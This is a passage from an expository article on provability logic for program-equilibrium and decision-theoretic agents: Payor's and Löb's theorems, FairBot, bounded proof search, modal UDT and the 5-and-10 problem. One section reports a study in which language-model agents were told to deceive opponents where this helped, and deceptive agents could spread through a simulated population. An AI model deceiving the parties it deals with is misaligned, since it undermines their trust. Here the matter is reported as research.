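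| 5 | □(□x → x) | from 4 by necessitation | It is verifiably trustworthy. |
| 6 | x | from 3 and 5 | It cooperates. |

The proof doesn't use D3, Löb's axiom or a specially built sentence like L, so the lemma already holds in K, which is GL without Löb's axiom. A commenter on Critch's first post gave a proof with possible worlds that works on every frame. Suppose the hypothesis is true at every world but x is false at some world u. Then □(□x → x) is false at u, so u sees a world v where □x is true and x is false. Since x is false at v, the same reasoning shows that v sees a world where x is false, which contradicts □x being true at v.

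Critch used the lemma to prove a theorem about groups, stated here for three agents. Let A₁, A₂ and A₃ be the statements that each agent cooperates, and let E be A₁ ∧ A₂ ∧ A₃. Each agent searches for proofs in its own extension of PA, with boxes □₁, □₂ and □₃, and □ₑX means that all three systems prove X. Suppose that for each agent i,

PA ⊢ □ᵢ(□ₑE → E) → Aᵢ.

Then PA ⊢ E. The three conditions combine to give □ₑ(□ₑE → E) → E, and applying the lemma with E as x proves the result. Necessitation and distribution hold for □ₑ because they hold for each of the three boxes.

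Critch estimated that this route takes about 6 lines of logic, compared with about 18 for one that starts by proving Löb's theorem. Most of that difference disappears if Löb's theorem is taken as given, because the proof that two different FairBots cooperate then takes only 5 lines.

### Where Löb's axiom is still needed

The lemma does not apply to FairBot. When FairBot plays its own copy, its cooperation x satisfies x ↔ □x. Take a model with a single world that sees itself, and let x be false there. Then □x is also false, so x ↔ □x is true. Necessitation and distribution preserve truth at every world, so we cannot use them to derive x from x ↔ □x. D3 also holds in this model, so adding it does not help unless we also have a sentence like L. Löb's axiom does help because it fails in this model, where □(□x → x) is true but □x is false.

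To use Payor's lemma, we therefore have to change the agent as well as the proof. The new agent must cooperate when it can prove □x → x, which is easier to prove than x. We must then check whether defectors can exploit this weaker condition.

Critch wrote that the lemma allows "unexploitable modal agents without Löb's Theorem". But the conditions in the group theorem only specify when an agent must cooperate, not when it must defect. CooperateBot satisfies them, though any defector can exploit it. To be safe, an agent must cooperate only if its condition holds. Suppose such an agent uses PA and cooperates exactly when □(□E → E).

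The one-world model shows that the rules behind Payor's lemma do not make this agent safe. Suppose another member of the group defects, so E is false. Then □E is false, and both □E → E and □(□E → E) are true, so the agent cooperates with the defector. Löb's axiom rules this out because, under it, □(□E → E) implies □E. If PA is sound, E is then true and everyone cooperates.

Against DefectBot, E is equivalent to ⊥, so the agent cooperates exactly if PA proves □⊥ → ⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. The agent defects because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. In any two-player game, Löb's axiom makes the agent's rule equivalent to □E, and the fixed point theorem then reduces this to FairBot's rule. The agent therefore takes the same actions as FairBot, although the proof that it cooperates with its copy is simpler.

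Commenters on Critch's post came close to raising this objection. One pointed out that the agents would cooperate if they could prove that no argument for cooperation exists, and another thought this would be self-destructive in most situations. Someone explained in reply that Löb's theorem prevents the agents from finding such a proof, and suggested that "two different weirdnesses are canceling each other out".

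They do not always cancel out when the agents use different proof systems, which the group theorem allows. Suppose agent 1 uses PA+1 and the group's rules list PA as agent 2's system, but agent 2 is DefectBot. E is again equivalent to ⊥, and □ₑE states that both PA+1 and PA prove a contradiction. PA+1 has the consistency of PA as an axiom, so it refutes □ₑE and therefore proves □ₑE → E. If agent 1 cooperates exactly when its condition holds, it cooperates and gets 0. Löb's theorem does not prevent this because PA+1, which proves the implication, is stronger than PA, one of the systems □ₑ refers to.

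A comment on the same post describes a safer rule for two players. Let A be the agent's cooperation and B its opponent's, and let the agent cooperate exactly if PA proves "if I provably cooperate, my opponent cooperates":

A ↔ □(□A → B).

The comment proves that A implies □B, using D3 but not Löb's axiom:

1. A is equivalent to a boxed sentence, so by D3 and distribution A → □A.
2. By D3 again, A → □□A.
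3. By distribution, □(□A → B) → (□□A → □B).
4. So A → □B.

If X stands for □A → B, then X is equivalent to □□X → B. The agent's definition therefore supplies a sentence similar to the one Löb's proof has to construct. We can prove that two agents with this rule cooperate without using Löb's theorem. From A → (□B → A) we get □A → □(□B → A), and the right side is the second agent's condition for cooperating, so □A → B. Necessitation then gives □(□A → B), which is the first agent's condition.

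| Rule for cooperating | Two copies cooperate by | A implies □B by |
|---|---|---|
| □B (FairBot) | Löb's theorem | definition |
| □(□E → E) | necessitation and distribution | Löb's axiom |
| □(□A → B) | necessitation and distribution | distribution and D3 |

For all three rules, the last step from □B to B requires PA to be sound.

### Replacing proof with probability

Alignment researchers were interested in Payor's lemma partly because Löb's theorem does not carry over to agents with probabilistic beliefs. Demski (2025) explained why in *Comparing Payor & Löb*. Löb's axiom and line 2 of Payor's proof together make □x equivalent to □(□x → x), so trusting one's belief about x amounts to believing x. With probabilities, the two can differ, because someone can be confident that their estimate of x is accurate and still consider x unlikely.

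Abram Demski had proposed a probabilistic version of Payor's lemma in March 2023, in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma*. In place of □x it uses B(x), which states that x has a probability above some fixed threshold c. The proof makes two assumptions:

- If the theory proves a, it proves that a has probability 1.
- If the theory proves a → b, it proves that b is at least as probable as a.

The first assumption gives necessitation. The second gives a weak form of distribution, in which B(x) implies B(y) if x → y is a theorem. Ordinary distribution fails because, if a → b and a each have a probability above c, the probability of b is only guaranteed to be above 2c − 1. A threshold of 0.9 therefore drops to 0.8, and repeated use of distribution, as in the proof of Löb's theorem, would keep lowering it. Payor's proof uses distribution only at line 2, where the implication is a tautology, so the weak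 form is enough. Demski left open whether the full set of axioms is consistent, since a theory that describes its own probabilities can contain sentences such as "this sentence has a probability below 0.5".

Kumar (2023), in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, tried to settle this with a logic that Paul Christiano proposed in 2012. That logic is consistent, and its probabilities satisfy a reflection principle: if the probability of a sentence is strictly between a and b, the statement that it is between a and b has probability 1. Kumar's derivation also assumed that a sentence has probability 1 if and only if the theory proves it. Demski replied that this is false. In Christiano's logic, the sentence "this sentence has a probability below 1" must have probability 1 but is neither true nor provable. Kumar later added a note calling the post's framing "somewhat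 confused" and asking readers not to take it literally, but stood by some of the core intuitions.

Another commenter considered agents that only probably cooperate when their condition is met. If each of three agents then cooperates with a probability above two thirds, the probability that all three cooperate is above zero, but may be small. Demski pointed out that this conclusion is about the agents' probability estimates, and implies actual cooperation only as far as those estimates are good.

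Defectors are a more serious problem for the probabilistic version. Demski suggested adding the axiom that if the theory refutes a, it proves that a has probability 0. Suppose an agent cooperates if and only if B(B(E) → E), and another member of the group is DefectBot. The theory refutes E, so it proves that E has probability 0. It therefore proves ¬B(E), and hence B(E) → E. By necessitation it proves B(B(E) → E), and the agent cooperates with DefectBot. This argument fails for provability, because PA can refute E without being able to prove ¬□E.

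In November 2025 Demski still did not know how to turn the lemma into a decision procedure for agents with probabilistic beliefs. LessWrong's reference page *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, describes a probabilistic version as useful "if it works out".

### Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length

No one could run FairBot as defined so far, because it has to defect when no proof of any length exists. In a 2016 paper, Critch replaced it with FairBotₖ, which looks only at proofs of up to k characters and defects if it finds none. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published a later version in 2019.

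□⟨k⟩A means "A has a proof of at most k characters". Critch counts characters because a three-line proof could have a line too long for any computer to store. The proof system uses binary, so the number k takes about lg k characters, where lg is the base-2 logarithm. The system also allows abbreviations, so a long number has to appear in full only once in a proof.

Each derivability condition now keeps track of length:

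| Condition | Unlimited proofs | Limited proofs |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | If PA ⊢ A, then PA ⊢ □A | If A has a proof of k characters, then PA ⊢ □⟨k⟩A |
| D2 | □(A → B) → (□A → □B) | □⟨a⟩(A → B) → (□⟨b⟩A → □⟨a+b+c⟩B) |
| D3 | □A → □□A | □⟨k⟩A → □⟨e(k)⟩□⟨k⟩A |

In D2, the constant c covers the extra characters needed to join two proofs. In D3, e(k) is the length needed to prove that a proof of k characters exists. Critch expects e(k) to be roughly proportional to k for theorem provers designed to make checking easy. The argument also uses the rule that if "for all k, A(k)" has a proof of N characters, then each instance A(k) has a proof of at most 2N + lg k characters plus a constant. This holds because the general proof stays the same and only the number k has to be added.

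Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem concerns a formula p(k) with one free variable and a computable limit f(k) on proof length. The limit must grow faster than e(g(k)) for every function g(k) that is at most proportional to lg k. The theorem states that if

PA ⊢ for all k, □⟨f(k)⟩p(k) → p(k),

then there is a number k₀ such that

PA ⊢ for all k > k₀, p(k).

If e(k) is proportional to k, the limit only has to grow faster than lg k. For example, f(k) = (lg k)² is enough.

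The proof follows the twelve lines of the ordinary proof, with L replaced by a formula L(k) equivalent to □⟨g(k)⟩L(k) → p(k). Critch chooses g so that g(k) grows faster than lg k but e(g(k)) grows more slowly than f(k).

1. Suppose L(k) has a proof of g(k) characters. By D3, a proof of at most e(g(k)) characters confirms this.
2. By D2, combining these two proofs gives a proof of p(k). Its length is g(k) + e(g(k)) plus a multiple of lg k, which is less than f(k) once k is large.
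3. By the hypothesis, p(k) is then true. So for all large k, □⟨g(k)⟩L(k) implies p(k), which is what L(k) states.
4. The argument so far is a single proof of fixed length that covers all large k. Each instance L(k) therefore has a proof whose length is at most a multiple of lg k, which is less than g(k) once k is large.
5. So □⟨g(k)⟩L(k) holds for all large k, and by step 3 so does p(k).

To apply this to FairBotₖ, let p(k) be the statement that it cooperates with a copy of itself. By FairBotₖ's definition, □⟨k⟩p(k) → p(k). Here f(k) = k, which satisfies the growth condition, so the two copies cooperate for every k above some k₀. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what FairBotₖ does against itself, and all of them initially gave either the wrong answer or an invalid argument for the right one. Most expected both proof searches to run until they reached the limit.

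### How long the search has to be

Critch also proved that agents with different code and different search limits can cooperate. An agent Aₖ is *G-fair* if it cooperates whenever it can prove, in at most k + G(ℓ) characters, that its opponent cooperates, where ℓ is the length of the opponent's code. Suppose f is a function that meets the growth condition of the bounded theorem but grows more slowly than k, and G is an increasing function with G(ℓ) > 6f(2^ℓ). Then for any two G-fair agents Aₖ and Bₖ, there is a threshold r such that Aₘ and Bₙ cooperate with each other for all m and n above r.

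The agents need the extra allowance G because a proof about Bₙ has to include n, which could be much larger than the other agent's own parameter m. Writing n takes about lg n characters, so Bₙ's code is at least that long, and an agent searches longer when its opponent's code is longer. If e(k) is proportional to k, we can use f(k) = (lg k)², and the requirement becomes G(ℓ) > 6ℓ². G(ℓ) = 7ℓ² meets this, so extra search length that grows in proportion to the square of the opponent's code length is enough.

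If the proof search limit is too small, cooperation fails even in easy cases. FairBotₖ defects against CooperateBot if k is too small for the short proof that CooperateBot cooperates, and two such FairBots defect against each other and earn 1 each. If a limit f(k) is less than lg k, a proof of p(k) within that limit cannot contain the number k. Critch's theorem shows that a sufficient k₀ exists but does not give its value. FairBotₖ is not exploitable even with a short search, because it cooperates only after finding a proof that its opponent cooperates.

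Even when the limit is sufficient, the search may be impractical, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. Duclaux and colleagues therefore prove theorems about what their agents do instead of running the agents' searches.

### Proving that a search fails

A successful search is easy to confirm by showing the proof it found, but confirming that a search failed can take a longer proof than the search was allowed to consider. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program called AntiBot, which looks for a proof of at most k characters that it defects against its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If the proof system is sound, AntiBot cannot find such a proof, so it defects. If every failed search of this kind had a certificate of at most k characters showing the resulting action, AntiBot's certificate would be a proof that it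 defects, and its search would have found it.

This causes trouble for agents like PrudentBot, which must prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot. With unlimited proof search, PrudentBot can prove this in PA+1. Duclaux and colleagues note that agents with limited searches can only raise their limit, and nobody knows by how much. The question depends on Con(n), the statement that no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. PA proves Con(n) for each n by a finite check. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the proof needs at least n^ε symbols for some ε > 0, but Duclaux and colleagues consider it open whether about n symbols are enough.

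The outcome of some matches depends on whether FairBotₖ can prove that its opponent's proof search fails. Suppose the opponent searches for a proof that it is playing a particular program other than FairBotₖ, and cooperates if it finds none. This opponent cooperates with FairBotₖ. To cooperate in return, FairBotₖ must prove that the search fails, and whether it can do so within k symbols is unknown.

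Bounded versions of Payor's agents have the same asymmetry. In a comment on his first post, Critch conjectured that x has a proof of medium length if there is a short proof that x is equivalent to "there is a long proof that if x has a short proof, then x". Suppose an agent follows this pattern, with E as x, in a group that includes DefectBot. If the long search has room to check every short proof and confirm that none proves E, the agent proves "if E has a short proof, then E" and cooperates with DefectBot. Löb's theorem prevents this when proof length is unlimited, but PA can rule out all proofs up to a fixed length. Another comment proposed making the inner limit slightly longer than the outer one, which is safer provided that the inner limit leaves room for a proof that the agent itself cooperates.

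Duclaux and colleagues settled the match between FairBotₖ and CupodBot, which Critch, Dennis and Russell had listed as open. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent defects. Its code is FairBotₖ's with cooperation and defection swapped. Duclaux and colleagues use a proof system that treats the two actions symmetrically, so swapping them in any proof gives another proof of the same length. Swapping them in both programs therefore reverses both moves. The swap also turns each program into the other, so if both made the same move, that move would be reversed even though the pair of programs was unchanged, which is impossible. One must therefore cooperate while the other defects. FairBotₖ never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates, for every k.

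### Agents that simulate their opponents

A program can also predict its opponent by running it. Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) proposed a program that cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates how its opponent would play against it and copies that move. When two copies meet, each level of simulation has a chance ε of being the last, so the process ends with probability 1. The innermost copy cooperates, and every level above it copies that move. The program resembles tit for tat, which starts a repeated game by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move.

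In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) asked whether this simulator would cooperate with agents that rely on proofs. Let A mean that FairBot cooperates and B that the simulator cooperates. FairBot's definition gives □B → A. The simulator either cooperates outright or copies FairBot, so A → B. Together these give □B → B, so by Löb's theorem PA proves B, and both cooperate.

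Another agent, CIMCIC, cooperates if PA proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Against the simulator, PA proves this directly from the simulator's code, without Löb's theorem, so CIMCIC cooperates.

PrudentBot must be adjusted because it requires its opponent to defect against DefectBot, and the simulator cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld therefore relaxed the requirement to a proof in PA+1 that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. PrudentBot and the simulator then cooperate if θ ≤ 1 − ε. If θ is higher, PrudentBot defects and the simulator cooperates only with probability ε.

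With this change, any two of the four programs cooperate and form an equilibrium, provided that ε is at most 2/3. That limit comes from Oesterheld's payoffs, which are 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 4 for defecting against a cooperator. A player who always defects against the simulator expects 4ε + (1 − ε), which exceeds 3 only if ε is greater than 2/3. CliqueBot cooperates with none of the four. The note mostly ignores limits on proof length, which Oesterheld says raise open problems for PrudentBot in particular.

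### Tournaments of programs

Duclaux and colleagues verified their results in Lean, using about 159,000 lines of code written mostly by AI agents over about two months. They used the verified outcomes to study a game in which each player picks one of eight programs. The programs are FairBotₖ, CupodBot, CooperateBot, DefectBot and four that simulate their opponents. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1.

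The equilibria of this game fall into three groups. In the first, both players always cooperate, and in the second, both always defect. The third contains a single equilibrium, in which the players choose among three programs at random, cooperate with each other with probability 11/18, and each expect a payoff of 3/2. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players choose FairBotₖ with probability at least 1/9, and no other program appears in all of them.

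The researchers also simulated populations in which programs that score higher become more common. Every randomly initialized population ended in full cooperation, often with a mix of FairBotₖ, CooperateBot and a tit-for-tat program. The outcomes of two of the matches depend on the unsolved question about Con(n), and these results assume that proofs of failed searches do not fit within the limit. Under the opposite assumption, 95.9% of the populations reached full cooperation.

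They then gave each program only probabilities for which program it was facing. More information generally led to more cooperation, both in equilibrium and in the simulated populations. They also proved that if each player can always switch to a program that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent, then any equilibrium in which the players don't randomize has the same outcome as an equilibrium of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that outcome is mutual defection.

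### Language models that write and read programs

Language models can read an opponent's code without a formal proof search. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using them as approximate interpreters of other agents' programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time on the original code and 84.2% after the researchers replaced all names with meaningless strings. Models were less accurate on strategies that use randomness.

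In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play each other. Each of the ten runs had ten stages. At each stage, each agent saw its opponent's previous program and wrote a new one. The new programs then received each other's code and played ten rounds of the game. Some agents were told simply to maximize their payoff, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where this helped.

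The programs analyzed their opponent's code much less after the first stage. The agents were still reacting to each other, since a judge model classified only 9.9% of the later programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous one. But in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma they soon settled on simple variants of tit for tat, which need only the history of play. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about one-shot games, where a program has no history and must use the opponent's code.

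Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to simulate which type of agent would spread through a population. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over and remain stable, depending on the starting mix. In a second game, where players collect colored coins on a grid and can take coins at the other's expense, the agents that simply maximized their payoff always took over. None of these experiments used formal verification, and the researchers left open whether machine-checkable proofs could show that code written by language models is safe.

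## Working out what an agent does when it chooses by proving consequences

FairBot and PrudentBot each follow a fixed rule for one game. A more general agent would receive a description of its situation and work out which action is best. It could search for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take action a, I get outcome u" and then take the action with the best proved outcome.

This design is a version of updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. According to *UDT with known search order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014), Dai's agent calculates the expected utility of each policy on the assumption that its own algorithm follows that policy, then picks the policy with the highest value. The calculation therefore covers everything that depends on the algorithm's output, including the actions of other copies of the agent and anyone's predictions about it.

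### The agent as a program

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts $1,000 in box 1. It puts $1,000,000 in box 2 if it predicts the agent will take only box 2, and otherwise leaves box 2 empty. The agent then takes either only box 2 or both boxes.

Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, wrote this as a program U that computes the payoff and calls the agent's program A. U calls A once to fill the boxes and again to see which boxes the agent takes, so the prediction is always right. A has the source code of both programs, but it can't simply run U, because U would run A again and neither would finish. Instead, A has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any given program halts. By asking about a program that searches for a proof of some sentence, A finds out whether a proof exists. Leaving out an opening rule that we will come to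 later, A then works as follows:

1. For each action a, find a utility u such that PA ⊢ (A = a) → (U = u). If there is none for some action, give up.
2. Take the action with the highest u.

In Newcomb's problem, PA can prove from U's code alone that taking only box 2 leads to 1,000,000 and taking both leads to 1,000. If these are the only utilities A finds, it takes only box 2. Slepnev, who developed the idea with Vladimir Nesov, notes that the same reasoning works in a Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of A. According to a comment on the post, games with different programs or unequal payoffs are much harder.

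### The agent as a set of modal equations

Fallenstein (2015), in *From halting oracles to modal logic*, showed how to compute such an agent's action in GL. In one example, action 1 pays 10 and action 2 pays 5. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that action 1 leads to 10, and otherwise takes action 2. Let p mean that the agent takes action 1, and q that the payoff is 10. The two programs give the equations

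q ↔ p and p ↔ □(p → q).

Replacing q with p turns the second equation into p ↔ □(p → p). PA proves every tautology, so the solution is ⊤. The agent takes action 1 and gets 10, and PA proves that it does.

If we swap the payoffs without changing the agent, the first equation becomes q ↔ ¬p. The second becomes p ↔ □(p → ¬p), which simplifies to p ↔ □¬p. We already found that the solution to this equation is □⊥. If PA is consistent, the agent takes action 2 and again gets 10, but this time PA cannot prove it.

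When there are more actions and outcomes, each has its own letter. Letters for actions can occur outside boxes in the universe's formulas, because U can run A. Every letter in the agent's formulas is inside a box, because A can only reason about U. The fixed point theorem therefore applies to the equations we get by substituting the universe's formulas into the agent's, and their solution is letterless.

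The version researchers usually study, modal UDT, goes through the outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it goes through the actions in order and takes the first one that PA proves leads to that outcome. If it finds no such proof for any outcome, it takes a default action.

### How an agent can end up taking the smaller bill

In the 5-and-10 problem, an agent that cares only about money chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, so U returns whatever number A returns. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use this problem to show how Löb's theorem can make a reasonable-looking agent take the $5 bill.

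Consider an agent that looks for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take 5, I get x, and if I take 10, I get y". It acts on the first proof it finds, taking 5 if x is greater than y and 10 otherwise. Let S be the sentence "if I take 5, I get 5, and if I take 10, I get 0".

1. Suppose S has a proof, and the agent finds it before a proof of any other sentence of this form.
2. The agent then takes 5, because 5 is more than 0.
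3. The first half of S is true, because U returns 5.
4. The second half is true because the agent does not take 10, and an implication with a false antecedent is true.
5. So S is true. If PA can carry out this argument, PA ⊢ □S → S.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ S. The agent finds the proof and takes 5.

The argument depends on step 1's assumption about search order. □S means only that a proof of S exists, and PA also has a straightforward proof that taking 10 leads to 10. To get □S → S, PA must prove that if S has a proof, the agent finds it first. Benson-Tilsen marks the steps that need this kind of knowledge about search order and points out that they cannot always be valid, because the same argument would then prove that the agent takes 10.

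An agent with an oracle shows how much the order matters. Suppose it checks possible utilities for each action in a fixed order and stores the first one it can prove. For action 5 it checks 5 first, and for action 10 it checks 0 before 10. Let p mean that the agent takes 5. Since U never returns 0, the sentence "if I take 10, I get 0" is equivalent to p. The agent therefore stores 0 for action 10 if □p is true, and otherwise stores 10. It takes 5 only in the first case, so

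p ↔ □p.

This is the equation for Henkin's sentence and for FairBot playing its own copy. By Löb's theorem PA proves p, and the agent takes 5. If the agent checked the value 10 before the value 0 for action 10, it would always store 10 and take the larger bill.

Demski and Garrabrant get the same failure by making 10 the default. Their agent takes 5 if it finds a proof of any sentence of this form with x greater than y, and otherwise takes 10. Finding the straightforward proof that 10 is better no longer stops the search, so the agent takes 5 if the search runs long enough.

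An agent that acts on the shortest proof would take 10 here, because the straightforward proof is short. But if we replace U with an equivalent program that is harder to analyze, the straightforward proof gets longer while the misleading one stays about the same length.

Slepnev, writing as cousin_it (2012), gave a concrete example in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. The agent receives a proof from a separate program Q and acts on it if it is valid. Action 1 pays 5 dollars and any other action pays 10. Q searches only for a proof that action 1 pays 5 and that not taking it pays at most 5. If Q finds one, the agent takes action 1, which makes the proved statement true. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists. Since Q ignores all other proofs, the argument needs no assumption about which proof comes first. The agent correctly verifies the proof, takes action 1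 and gets 5 dollars instead of 10.

Fallenstein's *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* explains that the problem arises when an agent compares its chosen action with one it does not take. An agent that only needs to prove that its action yields at least 7 would take 5 only after proving "if I take 5, I get at least 7". Taking 5 would make that sentence false, so this cannot happen if PA is sound. But an agent that takes 10 by default and switches only to a provably better action is still vulnerable, because it can prove that taking 10 yields 1 and then take 5.

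A counterpossible is a statement about what would follow if something logically impossible were true. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein argue that agents embedded in their environments need a theory of such statements. An implication in PA is a poor substitute because it is true whenever its antecedent is false.

### Taking any action that it provably won't take

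Nesov's repair is the opening rule of Slepnev's program. Before comparing actions, the agent checks whether PA proves that it will not take some action, and if so, it takes that action immediately. Slepnev calls this playing chicken with the universe. In the 5-and-10 problem, it blocks the misleading proof as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves of at least one action that the agent will not take it. The rule makes the agent take such an action, so PA has proved a false sentence. If PA is sound, this never happens.
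2. PA proves "if I take 10, I get 10" from U's code.
3. If PA also proved "if I take 10, I get 0", it would follow that the agent does not take 10, which step 1 rules out.
4. Similarly, PA proves no utility other than 5 for taking 5. The agent therefore compares 5 with 10 and takes 10.

The rule also breaks the argument that used Löb's theorem. If S had a proof, PA would prove that the agent does not take 10. The agent would then play chicken instead of acting on S, so PA can no longer prove that if S is provable, then S is true.

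We can see this level by level. Suppose the agent first checks whether PA proves that it won't take 10, then whether PA proves that it won't take 5.

| Level | □(it won't take 10) | □(it won't take 5) | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | 10, by the rule |
| 1 | false | true | 5, by the rule |
| 2 onward | false | false | 10, by comparing payoffs |

PA+2 therefore proves that the agent takes 10. If PA is sound, it cannot prove this, because it would then also prove that the agent won't take 5, which would make the agent take 5.

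Slepnev's post originally stated that a proof of the wrong utility would make the proof system inconsistent, and he changed this to "unsound" after a reader's correction. Consistency alone does not prevent the wrong choice. Suppose the agent searches for proofs in T, the theory that adds the false axiom □⊥ to PA. T proves that every sentence has a proof in T, including "the agent won't take 10". T therefore proves that the rule makes the agent take 10, and so proves that the agent won't take 5. But T is consistent, so it does not actually prove that the agent won't take 10. The agent's first check finds no proof that it won't take 10, its second check finds the proof that it won't take 5, and it takes 5.

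Benson-Tilsen showed that something like this rule is unavoidable for agents that store the first utility they can prove for each action. A search order guarantees the best action in every simple universe only if it starts, for every action, with a value at least as high as any possible utility. If PA proved that such an agent won't take an action, it would also prove that the action leads to this top value, and the agent would take that action or another with the same value. Modal UDT has the rule built in because it also starts with the best outcome.

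Benson-Tilsen still found the repair unsatisfying, because the agent sabotages its knowledge of itself. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. In one framework for assigning probabilities to logical sentences, the analogous rule is to take any action that has probability 0, but this may only make the action's probability infinitesimal.

Uncertainty about the action does not solve the problem by itself. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be disastrous because it would then be malfunctioning. If it goes left for this reason, its reasoning has gone wrong even though neither action has probability 0. Occasionally forcing the agent to try a random action gives it evidence, but only about what happens when it acts unpredictably.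 For example, a job applicant who occasionally steals at random might get away with it, but an interviewer who can read the applicant's source code would not hire one who steals as a policy.

### When modal UDT gets the best outcome

Modal UDT does as well as possible on fair, or provably extensional, problems. A problem is fair if GL proves that any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. This holds if the letters for the agent's action occur only outside boxes in the universe's formulas.

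*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* compares modal UDT with any other agent whose formulas have every letter inside a box. Suppose the other agent takes action i in a fair problem and gets outcome j. If modal UDT searches for proofs in a sound extension of PA that proves both of these facts, it gets an outcome at least as good as j:

1. The extension proves that the other agent takes i and gets j.
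2. By fairness, it also proves "if modal UDT takes i, it gets j".
3. Modal UDT searches from the best outcome down, so it either acts on this proof or has already acted on a proof of an outcome at least as good.
4. The extension is sound, so modal UDT gets the outcome in the proof it acts on.

A comment on the post credits Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff with a simplification. The facts in step 1 are letterless, so some PA+n proves them. So for every fair problem there is an n for which modal UDT with PA+n does at least as well as every competitor. To find such an n, we need only consider agents that always take the same action, because there is one for each action and fairness makes the outcome depend only on the action.

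No single n works for all fair problems. Suppose there are two actions, and an agent gets the better of two outcomes only if its action differs from the one that PA-based modal UDT takes in this same problem. The problem is fair because modal UDT's action is given by a fixed letterless sentence. Modal UDT gets the worse outcome because its action cannot differ from itself, while a program that always takes the other action gets the better outcome.

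Calculating the levels shows that modal UDT takes action 1 at level 0, action 2 at level 1 and action 1 from level 2 onward. PA+2 therefore proves that modal UDT takes action 1, and hence that action 2 leads to the better outcome. A version of modal UDT that uses PA+2 takes action 2 and succeeds, but we can build another problem of this kind around that version.

The optimality result can fail if the outcome depends on what PA proves about the agent, even in simple cases.

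In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills box 2 only if PA proves that the agent takes only box 2. Suppose PA proved this of modal UDT. Then PA would also prove "if I take both boxes, I get 1,001,000", because it could refute the antecedent. This is the best possible outcome, so modal UDT would take both boxes, and PA would have proved something false. So if PA is sound, it has no such proof, box 2 is empty, and modal UDT gets at most 1,000. A program that always takes only box 2 gets 1,000,000.

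In a modified 5-and-10 problem, action 2 gives 5, and action 1 gives 10 unless PA proves that the agent won't take it, in which case it gives 0. Modal UDT takes action 1 only at level 0, where every boxed sentence is true, including "PA proves that I won't take action 1". PA therefore proves that action 1 leads to 0, and modal UDT takes action 2. A program that always takes action 1 gets 10 if PA is consistent. Modal UDT with PA+1 also takes action 1 and gets 10, but it fails if the payoff depends on proofs in PA+1 instead.

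**No such agent can win both of the following problems.** In one, the agent wins if PA proves that it takes action 1, and in the other, if PA proves that it takes action 2. Any agent whose formulas have every letter inside a box makes the same move at level 0 in both problems, so if PA is sound, it loses at least one of them. No modal agent can get both FairBot and UnfairBot to cooperate, for the same reason. Using a stronger proof system does not help.

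### Which theorems the results need

| Result | What the proof uses |
|---|---|
| Computing modal UDT's action | existence and uniqueness of fixed points, arithmetical soundness |
| An agent takes 5 because of a misleading proof | Löb's theorem and, for some agents, facts about search order that PA can prove |
| The repair rule blocks misleading proofs | soundness of PA |
| Modal UDT does best in fair problems | arithmetical soundness, soundness of PA+n, the fact that letterless sentences settle at some level |
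| No agent of this kind wins both prediction problems | every boxed formula is true at level 0, soundness of PA |

None of these proofs needs Solovay's theorem. Fallenstein's *From halting oracles to modal logic* does use the fact that GL proves a letterless formula exactly when PA proves its translation. The direction from PA to GL is a case of arithmetical completeness, but for letterless formulas it doesn't need Solovay's construction. The post uses this fact only to check that ⊤ solves the equation in the example, and GL proves that directly.

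The comment that simplifies the optimality result relies on the fact that, for each letterless formula, some ¬□ⁿ⊥ settles it. The comment calls this an unpublished folk theorem, but a follow-up note points out that the proof is in Boolos's textbook. *A primer on provability logic*, which these posts build on, uses the full completeness theorem only for the shortcut mentioned earlier.

Benson-Tilsen's proofs cite Σ₁-completeness, the result that PA proves every true sentence of the form "some number passes this mechanical check". This is a different result from Solovay's completeness theorem.

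## Checking whether an agent can trust a successor that reasons as it does

An agent may be able to write another program to act in its place. In a 2013 draft, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that do this repeatedly and called them tiling agents, because the same design repeats through time as a tile repeats across a floor. According to LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, the question is how the first agent can trust that the later ones will keep goals similar to its own.

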